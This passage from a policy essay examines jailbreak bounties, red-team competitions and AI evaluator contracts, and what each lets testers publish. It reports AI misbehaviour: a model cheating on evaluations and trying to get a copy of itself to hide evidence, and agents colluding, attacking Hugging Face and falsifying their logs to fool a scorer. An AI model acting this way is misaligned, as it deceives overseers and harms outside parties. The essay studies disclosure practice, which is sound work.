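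Jailbreaks came up 11 times, and only three companies accepted them, or 27% of the mentions and about 1% of the whole sample. Under the same policies, companies were much more likely to accept flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. All nine mentions of unauthorised access to data were in scope, as were 10 of the 14 mentions of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read.

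Companies gave several reasons for turning away jailbreaks and similar problems. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI argued that safety problems in a model aren't separate flaws that it can fix directly. Eight companies, including OpenAI, directed people reporting AI problems to an unpaid channel, such as an email address or a form. These people may be freer to publish than they would be under a bounty, because someone who sends an email hasn't necessarily accepted any rules about publishing.

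A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has patched AI vulnerabilities that its policy doesn't mention. The 1% figure includes only companies that explicitly promise to consider jailbreaks, and the share that would consider one is probably higher.

The study gives only a rough idea of what companies let testers publish. Among policies that mentioned AI, 56% had a section on disclosure, compared with 50% of the others. But such a section may forbid or allow publication, and the researchers didn't measure what testers published. They also couldn't examine private bounties, which Anthropic and OpenAI use for the jailbreaks that worry them most. Companies rarely changed their policies to deal with AI before 2023, and the study's record of changes stops in August 2025, before most of the programmes below took their present form.

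### Five programmes at two companies

| Programme | Who may enter | Jailbreaks in scope | What a tester may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public security bounty | Anyone who accepts the rules | No | A finding, once Anthropic confirms the timing in writing |
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Universal ones that reveal biological threat information | That the programme exists and that they belong to it |
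| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone, reportedly without an NDA | Ones that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5 | Reportedly a finding, once the timing is agreed |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Universal ones that defeat a set of biology questions | Nothing about their findings, under the terms of the 2025 and spring 2026 rounds |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Open to the public | No | Not stated in the announcement |

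**Anthropic's public security bounty** covers the company's infrastructure and code. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing. However, testers may not reveal even that a vulnerability exists until Anthropic gives written permission, and Anthropic sets no deadline for responding. If Anthropic cooperates, this is ordinary coordinated disclosure. If it doesn't reply, HackerOne's 30-day default may not help the tester, because a company's own policy usually overrides the default.

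Testers in this bounty may also report similar flaws to other companies, and Anthropic promises never to stop them.

**The Model Safety Bug Bounty** is far stricter. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. The rules in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) let participants say that the programme exists and that they take part. They need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or anything about the questions, the safeguards or the other participants. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit, at any time, without further obligation to them.

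Anthropic also wants this programme to be a central channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public, and the published rules make no exception for those. The rules as written may therefore stop a participant from discussing a jailbreak she saw on social media and then reported, though Anthropic seems unlikely to enforce this.

Some rounds of the programme test safeguards that Anthropic has not yet released, as did an earlier bounty announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Keeping flaws confidential does users little harm in those rounds, but the same rules apply to flaws in products people already use.

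**The cyber jailbreak programme** dates from July 2026, when Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model after a government-ordered suspension. Quartz (2026) reported at the time that a HackerOne programme was planned. Anthropic later announced that it was open but gave no terms for publication. The terms in the table come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who also report that the programme pays nothing and lets testers report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. They have sharply criticised Anthropic's other terms, so they had no obvious reason to describe these too favourably.

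**OpenAI's biology bounties**, *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), put all prompts, completions, findings and communications under an NDA. The first offered $25,000 for a single prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten biological and chemical questions. The second offered the same for five questions put to GPT-5.5. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Accepted applicants still have to sign an NDA.

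In the first two rounds, only the first person to find a true universal jailbreak could claim the full reward, though OpenAI could give smaller awards at its discretion. Someone who came second could receive nothing and still be permanently bound to confidentiality.

**OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty**, which opened in March 2026, pays for reports of problems such as an attacker taking control of someone else's AI agent. OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks from it and pointed people who find them to its private campaigns. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether testers may publish their findings. According to a 2024 version of its programme page, OpenAI's older security bounty followed Bugcrowd's standard disclosure terms. If the newer bounty does the same, testers need OpenAI's consent to publish.

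All three Anthropic programmes run on HackerOne and collect findings from outsiders, but their disclosure rules range from allowing publication at an agreed time to banning it permanently. This variation fits the premise about contracts.

Suppose Ana finds a jailbreak that makes Fable 5 help with both cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that also works on an OpenAI model. If she reports it as a cyber jailbreak, she can warn OpenAI and publish once she and Anthropic agree on a date, but she isn't paid. If she enters the Model Safety Bug Bounty instead, she may earn $35,000, but she can't publish even after a fix, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it legally unclear whether she could tell OpenAI. If she reports it to both programmes, both sets of rules cover the technique, and she would need a lawyer to tell her which set applies.

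### What competition organisers released

The organiser of a competition can publish results even if no entrant does. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic and HackerOne invited researchers to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Constitutional Classifiers, a system of filters that blocks harmful questions and answers. Entrants had to get past eight levels, each with a question related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

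HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and $55,000 in rewards. Four teams passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal jailbreak, and two needed several different ones. HackerOne also names four broad kinds of technique that worked and describes each in a line.

HackerOne's account gives only aggregate counts and a very thin technical description. It includes no prompts or model answers, and for some levels it omits the number of entrants who passed, so readers can't work out what share of the successful jailbreaks it covers. HackerOne also sells this kind of testing, and the piece reads partly as an advertisement. Still, the event covered some of the most dangerous subjects, and the organisers could tell the public how often the safeguards failed without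 publishing anything that would help someone build a weapon.

The organisers of the Gray Swan agent competition, which the UK's AI Security Institute helped to judge in 2025, published more. Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The organisers reported those totals in a research paper, analysed how well attacks carried over from one model to another, and turned some of the successful attacks, chosen for their impact, into a benchmark for testing other models. The benchmark therefore isn't a representative sample of the 60,000, many of which were presumably variations on the same ideas.

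In 2025, OpenAI ran a contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, offering $500,000 in prizes for flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. It promised to publish a report and an open dataset based on the findings it validated. A month later, it announced the GPT-5 biology bounty, which put every finding under an NDA.

The subject matter probably explains most of this difference, since the Kaggle contest asked for behaviour such as deception rather than information about weapons. OpenAI's ability to fix flaws can't explain it, because OpenAI can repair GPT-5 on its own servers but promised to publish the flaws of gpt-oss, which it can't repair in copies people have already downloaded.

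An organiser can also withhold the results. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days testing AI products at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. NIST, the US standards agency, ran the exercise with the testing organisation Humane Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the participants found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. Some products disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks, and Meta's Llama model gave information about joining terrorist groups.

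The organisers completed a report, but nobody published it. The Decoder's account relies on *WIRED*, whose sources said that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that similar studies had also been very difficult to release under President Biden. One participant suspected hostility to the exercise's diversity-related topics. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the account of the motive relies on unnamed sources, but nobody seems to dispute that the report exists.

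None of the three premises explains this case. The companies had sent representatives to the event, but the reporting doesn't suggest that they suppressed anything or that an NDA blocked the report. If the sources are right, a public body withheld the findings for reasons of its own. Having an organiser other than the developer makes publication possible, but that organiser may have its own reasons not to publish.

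Almost everything the public knows about these four events comes from an organiser or a journalist. The public learned of the 139 findings because people who knew about the exercise talked to *WIRED*, but a participant in one of the biology bounties would break her NDA by doing the same.

### The case for keeping biological jailbreaks secret

The details of a software flaw usually do little harm once users have installed the fix. But instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after the model that gave them is fixed, and the method used to get them may also work on another company's model.

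The developer may also be unable to fix the flaw completely. An embargo on a software flaw can end when the patch is released. But if a developer has blocked one version of a jailbreak and can't rule out similar ones, as statements by Google and OpenAI imply, publication may never become safe.

A case from 2026 gives this some support. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, a researcher working with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He reported the two to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. Months later he tried one again, and its prompts still worked. The account is second-hand and gives only his side. If it's accurate, publishing the prompts when Anthropic marked them as resolved would have made a working jailbreak public.

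But the case is also a reason not to require permanent silence, because the public learned of the problem only from a researcher who was free to talk about it. The Model Safety Bug Bounty forbids participants to disclose resolved jailbreaks without consent, so a participant who found that one still worked could tell only Anthropic.

Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, keeping a jailbreak confidential can lower its score. Anthropic adds up scores on four questions: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score on the last question, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. Graders may raise the final rating if no fix is likely soon.

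This scale makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, because attackers can't use vulnerabilities they don't know about. But if a developer used it to judge its own record, each finding it kept secret would make that record look better, and publication would count against the tester who insisted on it.

An example in the same document supports a time limit on embargoes. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gives an attacker nothing and gets the lowest rating. In cybersecurity, a secret can therefore lose its value to attackers within a few years. Instructions for a biological weapon may stay useful for longer, which is a reason for a longer embargo in biology.

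Anthropic expects others to act faster when it finds the flaw. In November 2026, its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* cut the time it gives other organisations before publishing flaws in their software from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest. Jailbreaks needn't have the same deadline as software flaws, because a software company can usually patch its product, while Anthropic may not be able to patch a jailbreak fully. But the public rules of the Model Safety Bug Bounty don't set any deadline.

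The danger of biological information justifies withholding prompts, model answers and perhaps any useful description of the technique, but not obviously the number of universal jailbreaks testers found in a year or how long the developer took to respond. Anthropic released comparable totals for its February 2025 challenge. If a flaw has no complete fix, the public has more reason to know about it, because it will remain for a long time.

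### Narrower NDAs and a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept part of the case for secrecy. Their August 2026 proposal would keep full prompts and harmful outputs under NDA but let testers publish general summaries once the vulnerability is fixed or a set period has passed. Testers could also tell governments about the vulnerability, as well as other developers whose models share it, without waiting for permission.

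The set period addresses the objection that a jailbreak may never have a complete fix, because the embargo would end anyway. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also doubt the objection. They dispute Google's claim that fixes need long-term work, and point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Those methods may work on many jailbreaks, but blocking a known class doesn't show that a model is safe from new ones.

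They suspect that developers also want to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a risk could help someone sue a developer for negligence. Both motives are plausible, but the evidence is indirect, and a company worried only about biological weapons could have written the same NDAs.

Their strongest evidence is the difference between Anthropic's two jailbreak programmes. They argue that Anthropic opened its cyber programme because the government had put it under pressure over Fable 5, and that the severity of the risk doesn't explain why the biology programme stayed closed. The timing is consistent with this, but Anthropic gives another explanation in its account of the cyber safeguards, which is that defenders gain more than attackers from responsible disclosure of software flaws. It is much harder to name the defenders who would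 gain from a biological jailbreak. Two programmes at one company are not enough evidence to show which explanation is right.

Barton-Cooper's experience shows what a tester may publish without an NDA. In October 2025 he found a universal jailbreak in a model from xAI, now called SpaceXAI, whose bounty excludes problems with its models. He sent the company redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. His essay with Gleave discloses that the jailbreak exists and what it produced. It leaves out the dangerous part, how the jailbreak worked, as he thinks an NDA should require. They say that many other people who find jailbreaks simply post them on X.

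NDAs may also put off some testers a developer would like to recruit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on the forum Hacker News who was interested in the GPT-5.5 biology bounty but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. A few forum comments aren't enough to estimate how many good testers stay away, and OpenAI hasn't said how many applicants withdraw when they see the contract.

Under their other immediate proposals, developers would publish the criteria they use to grade a jailbreak's severity, and a tester who disagreed with a grade could ideally appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, which would appear in published statistics. Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover more kinds of harm. Developers would also share jailbreaks and defences with one another more regularly, through an agreement that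 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged.

In the longer run they want a clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, to take over much of this work. A tester who found a jailbreak in four companies' models would report it once. The clearinghouse would check who the tester was, grade the finding with specialists' help, and notify all four companies and the relevant governments at the same time under an embargo. After the embargo it would help the tester publish, pay a bounty from money the companies contributed, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

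Those statistics would help supply the total number of jailbreaks, which outsiders now lack when they try to work out what share becomes public. A clearinghouse would keep one count and apply one standard to the findings it received. It probably wouldn't receive findings from contracted testing before a model's release, since the proposal is for reports on models already in use.

The plan has three weaknesses. A clearinghouse that relied on developers for its bounty money might hesitate to embarrass them. It would also hold working jailbreaks for every major model, which criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. Finally, developers would have to agree to take part, and those with the worst figures would have the least reason to do so.

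Barton-Cooper and Gleave also don't specify how long the embargo should last, except that it should allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would need a fixed limit, like CERT/CC's 45 days, and for biology jailbreaks it would have to set that limit without knowing whether there would ever be a complete fix.

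## What contracted auditors publish

Audit firms can negotiate a right to publish more easily than bounty hunters can, but in ordinary software work most of their reports stay confidential. Outside evaluators of AI models publish, sometimes at great length, but the developer usually reads the text first and can remove parts of it.

### Confidential and published software audits

In a penetration test, a common kind of security audit, a client pays a firm to attack its systems for a few weeks and report what worked. The client usually owns the report, and it can dispute the facts or severity ratings in a draft before the firm finishes it. Even a firm that keeps the copyright can't publish a report full of the client's confidential information. The client may also ask for a short summary to show its customers, which gives the dates, the scope and the number of serious flaws but doesn't explain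 how to exploit them. Some contracts forbid the firm to name the client, so outsiders may never learn that an audit took place. Technology companies typically bar the firms they work with from sharing confidential information without consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

Some clients publish the whole report. Trail of Bits, an American security firm, keeps a public collection of reports that its clients have agreed to release. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund arranges audits of open-source software and publishes the results. In 2019 the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud software, paid Trail of Bits and another firm to audit Kubernetes and then released their reports. A few years earlier, members of the public donated money for an audit of TrueCrypt, an encryption program whose developers were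 anonymous.

The people who paid for these audits had reasons to want them published. TrueCrypt's donors wanted to know whether they could trust the program, so they needed a report they could read. The Kubernetes foundation serves many companies that run the software and need to know its weaknesses. Attackers can already study open-source code, so a report on it helps them less than a report on a bank's private servers would. Some commercial clients publish audits to reassure customers, as the voting company Voatz did, and governments may publish reviews they commission, as Switzerland did with its online voting system.

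These cases show that the contract terms governing what an auditor may publish depend on why the client ordered the audit. The collections also give little indication of what share of audits become public, because a client can keep an embarrassing report out of them and nobody outside the firms knows the total number of reports.

### What an AI evaluator signs

OpenAI has its outside assessors sign NDAs, and it published excerpts from its contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). One excerpt lets assessors use their results non-commercially in research and academic publications, provided they don't reveal OpenAI's confidential information without written permission and OpenAI approves the text in writing before publication. OpenAI says it reviews the text for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing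 approval.

Confidential information includes the assessor's own results if they come from a model that the public can't yet use. It also includes the terms of the contract, so an assessor who thought a clause unfair would need permission to quote it.

Suppose Ana has joined an audit firm and tries her screenplay trick on a model that OpenAI will release next month. Her notes contain the prompts, the fraudulent emails and a success rate of 70%, and all of this is confidential as soon as she writes it down. Once OpenAI releases that version of the model, her results no longer count as the output of a non-public model, but she still needs written approval to publish them. Suppose she also measured how convincing the emails from a version without safeguards were. If OpenAI never releases that version, those results stay confidential.

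Another excerpt has looser terms, which end confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempt non-commercial research results from a publicly available version of the technology. It uses different names for the parties, so it probably comes from a different contract. Under those terms, Ana could publish her jailbreak after the model's release without asking anyone, which a participant in OpenAI's biology bounty could never do.

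OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results.

### METR's reports on OpenAI's models

METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models work on their own, has been unusually open about the terms it works under. It doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free use of their models. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under what it called a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check for confidential information and leave its conclusions about risk alone. It reports that it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone.

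OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight that the public could rely on.

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. METR reported that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. For example, the model exploited bugs in one task to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the answer.

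METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated the attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three figures and explained why it trusted none of them. It also disclosed that OpenAI's incident records included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An outsider could have noticed the cheating after release but would not have had those records.

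METR's report on GPT-5 in 2025 went through a similar review. In an online discussion of the report, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had redacted:

- further details and the exact language of an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August.

Sato said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. That is reassuring about pressure from OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether readers can check the conclusions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to the checklist's questions made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. The public has to take part of the reason for that confidence on trust.

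In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR saw the unredacted text, a draft critique by Anthropic's own staff and the evidence behind a decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. It largely agreed with Anthropic. But the material METR could not publish at the time included Anthropic's answers to a similar checklist.

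METR sometimes evaluates models without the developer's involvement. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations and marks two from early 2025, on the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as having no company involvement. METR did not have to seek a developer's approval for those reports. However, it can only work this way on models that are already available, and it has no access to the developer's internal records.

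### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. Many of the exercises could not be solved in the intended way. AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared message board and worked together to cheat. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how OpenAI would score their work.

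OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems. They published their joint report as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

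OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could broadly describe the scope and terms of the work, but it could redact anything else that wasn't public. The investigators wrote at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on matters that weren't confidential, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They stood by their claims, but METR had made no such changes to the tone of its GPT-5.6 Sol report two months earlier.

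The investigators had seven questions to answer, one of them added by OpenAI, which also chose the dates the questions covered. The agreed scope excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators also did not examine the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. These limits probably kept more from the public than the redactions did, because the investigators had no findings to publish on the topics they left out.

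Getting enough data was also a problem. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and then some 200 more. When the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, they realised that the records were missing most of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the records covered roughly 30% of that activity. On the third visit, it supplied about 1,200 records, some of which the investigators already had. The agents in the combined set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board.

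The investigators learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own records. If OpenAI had allowed only one visit, the report would have missed one of its main findings, even if the investigators had been free to publish every word they wrote.

The report appeared on 26 August, 28 days after the investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI and 44 days after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Both intervals are much shorter than Project Zero's usual 90 days, though the incident was already public and OpenAI was under pressure to explain it.

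### From an agent's record to a public summary

The falsified records are a case where the published account gives less detail. Some agents had found a way to make the log show a different command from the one they had run. They hoped to fool a scorer that they wrongly believed would check the log for cheating. This is close to an AI vulnerability as well as bad behaviour, because a weakness in the software around the model let the agents deceive anyone who relied on the log.

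| Stage | What it contained | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' records | About 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long | Some activity that the system hadn't saved |
| Investigators' analysis | More than 1,000 pages, mostly written by AI agents | Whatever those agents overlooked, including falsified commands that an early search missed |
| Private report to OpenAI | Over 100 word-for-word extracts from agents' reasoning, on all subjects | Material the investigators didn't select |
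| Public report | At least 96 agents' records with falsified commands, and how the method worked | All but 30 of the word-for-word extracts, some of which became paraphrases |
| Opening of the public summary | Agents tried to tamper with logs | The number of cases and how they did it |

OpenAI was responsible for only one of these losses. The investigators had more material than three people could read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it, although some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. They admit that the model made mistakes and that they can't rule out deliberate deception. Greenblatt (2026) condensed the report for the public summary, as any author would.

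Of the levels of disclosure set out earlier, the published report provides extensive technical description but much less of the full data. It reproduces fewer than a third of the private report's extracts word for word, but readers can still learn what the agents did, roughly how often and why.

OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for the limit on extracts, whereas in the biology bounties the concern was that full data could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI sometimes also cited intellectual property when it redacted the evidence for a number. The investigators estimated that system resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board. A direct calculation gave 7.5%, which the investigators considered too high, but OpenAI redacted their reasons. The difference hardly matters here, but in a dispute over how dangerous a model is, a similar redaction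 could leave readers unable to tell which figure to believe.

OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day. The investigators hadn't seen it beforehand and weren't asked to check it. OpenAI could describe the main model involved as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, while it redacted some of what the investigators had written about how the company trained and used that model.

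### Other evaluators

The other main evaluators have said less about their terms. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers, and Irregular tests how well models can hack.

| Evaluator and subject | Who published | Developer's control | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5 | METR, with a section in OpenAI's system card | OpenAI reviewed the text | Technical description |
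| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | OpenAI approved the text | Technical description, with three estimates and examples |
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report | METR | METR couldn't publish some answers | METR's conclusions and a list of what it saw |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | METR and Redwood | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | Technical description and 30 raw extracts |
| Apollo on OpenAI's o1 | Apollo | OpenAI reviewed the text | A separate report |
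| Irregular on GPT-5 | Irregular | OpenAI reviewed the text | A separate report |

A system card is a document about a model that the developer publishes when releasing it. For many outside tests, the card contains the developer's summary of the results, and the evaluator may publish a longer version if the developer approves. The developer's version is sometimes clearer. When a reader asked exactly which version of GPT-5 METR had tested, Sato conceded that OpenAI's card was clearer than METR's report.

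OpenAI has also published outsiders' criticisms itself. Before it released gpt-oss for download, it asked outside experts to review how it had estimated the worst harm someone could do by retraining the model. It then listed which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. If the list is complete, readers can see what share of the advice OpenAI accepted, which is rare in this field.

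Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models with the companies' cooperation. OpenAI lists its work with both but doesn't say on what terms they may publish. The British institute has released at least one incident report, about agents that did things they weren't supposed to during hacking tests. Government agencies can also withhold findings, as NIST, which CAISI is part of, did with its 2024 exercise. Publicly funded evaluators don't depend on developers for money, but they may still depend on them for access to unreleased models.

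Gleave's non-profit, FAR.AI, has trouble earlier, when it reports its findings to companies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the companies listen but dispute the findings' severity, decide for themselves when to update the safeguards and don't promise to act at all. If a developer persuades an evaluator to call a serious flaw moderate, the public may see a milder report with no redactions.

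### Whether audits bury findings

Critics can argue that audits keep findings hidden, because the developer chooses the auditor, helps set the questions, supplies the data, reads the draft and can refuse permission to publish. Readers of a redacted report can at least see that something is missing, but if a report is never published, the public may never learn that it exists.

Evaluators can reply that most of these findings would not exist without the contract. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was never released, and OpenAI had shut it down even for its own researchers. Hugging Face could publish what it saw of the attack, but it couldn't read the agents' reasoning or explain why they attacked. Without a redacted report by outsiders, readers would have had only OpenAI's account of that.

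That reply is persuasive for internal records and unreleased models, but weaker for jailbreaks in public products, which outsiders find on their own. If an auditor and an outsider find the same jailbreak in a public chatbot, the auditor didn't need her privileged access to find it, and her contract may be the only reason she can't describe it.

METR's reports also mostly cover what a model can do by itself, how it behaves and whether the developer would notice a problem, while a biology bounty produces ways to get around a safeguard. METR's long reports therefore don't prove that an auditor who found a universal jailbreak could publish a long report too.

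OpenAI approved METR's account of a model that cheats and conceals misbehaviour, while the announced terms of its biology bounties put every finding under an NDA. Both groups of testers were bound to confidentiality. An NDA lets the developer decide whether findings are published, and it has more reason to approve a report that contains no instructions for building a weapon and will make the developer's safety work more credible.

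The published cases can't show how often developers refuse permission to publish. The evaluators whose reports are public may be the ones who got permission, and nobody publishes a list of refusals.

Details of the method matter more in AI than in ordinary software. A penetration tester can usually show whether an attack works, but the result of an AI evaluation may change with the prompt or the tools. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether results mean much outside the settings of the test. A published conclusion is hard to use without those settings, even if the evaluator reached it honestly.

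### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon made a similar promise and spoke of "editorial independence". Later that month both companies were among several AI developers that signed a one-page accord at the White House, pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and according to Reuters it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. It therefore gives the public no right to read the results.

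Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a letter that more than 200 researchers had signed by October. They asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they also argued that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company.

Concerns about trade secrets soon complicated the promises. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take secrets to rivals, and one proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work. OpenAI replied that it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could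 disclose whether it had made major redactions.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the most detailed. Six people from Apollo will spend four months on the work and publish two reports, including a list of questions they couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions merely because a finding makes OpenAI look bad. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

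This clearly improves on the 2025 contract excerpts, which didn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. But Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Ana that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the logs are missing and OpenAI won't confirm the story, she can't publish what the engineer said, but she can report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits her conclusions.

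The other three agreements vary:

- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's own proposal.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside the models. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings.

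thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat and can talk only to certain people, and none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

The limit on conversations matters more because of an earlier dispute. In the autumn OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who saw colleagues fired may tell evaluators less, which would leave evaluators with less to publish.

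Access may eventually depend less on goodwill, because Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. How much the public learns will depend on whether developers must publish the auditors' reports, publish a summary, or only show that an audit took place.

Anthropic chose Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides establish a working relationship.

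## How personal ties to a developer affect reporting

If Anthropic really gives evaluators it already knows more freedom to publish than new ones, a long relationship with a developer can help a tester publish. The premise about personal ties predicts instead that people close to a developer will report a flaw privately and not publish it.

### Five kinds of tie

Testers with personal ties to a developer often have a contract with it too. One way to separate the effects of the two is to ask what a tester would do if she had never signed an NDA. If Ana would then publish her screenplay jailbreak, the contract was keeping her quiet. If she still wouldn't, the reason could be a tie to the developer, or just her own view that publishing is unwise.

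| Tie | Why Ana might keep quiet without an NDA | How the tie could help her publish |
|---|---|---|
| Past or hoped-for employment | She wants a job or a reference, or feels loyal to old colleagues | She knows the system, so her account is hard to dismiss |
| Funding | The developer might not renew it | It pays for work she couldn't otherwise do |
| Repeat contracts | The developer can hire someone else next time | The developer trusts her to leave out dangerous details |
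| Privileged access | The developer can withdraw it | She can check whether a fix works |
| Acquaintance with staff | Publishing would embarrass people she likes | They can find whoever has to approve her text |

According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), a paper on the work of people who attack AI systems to test them, companies often reward outside experts with prestige, free use of models or job opportunities instead of money. A single arrangement may include several of these rewards. A tester who accepts free use in the hope of a job could lose both by annoying the company.

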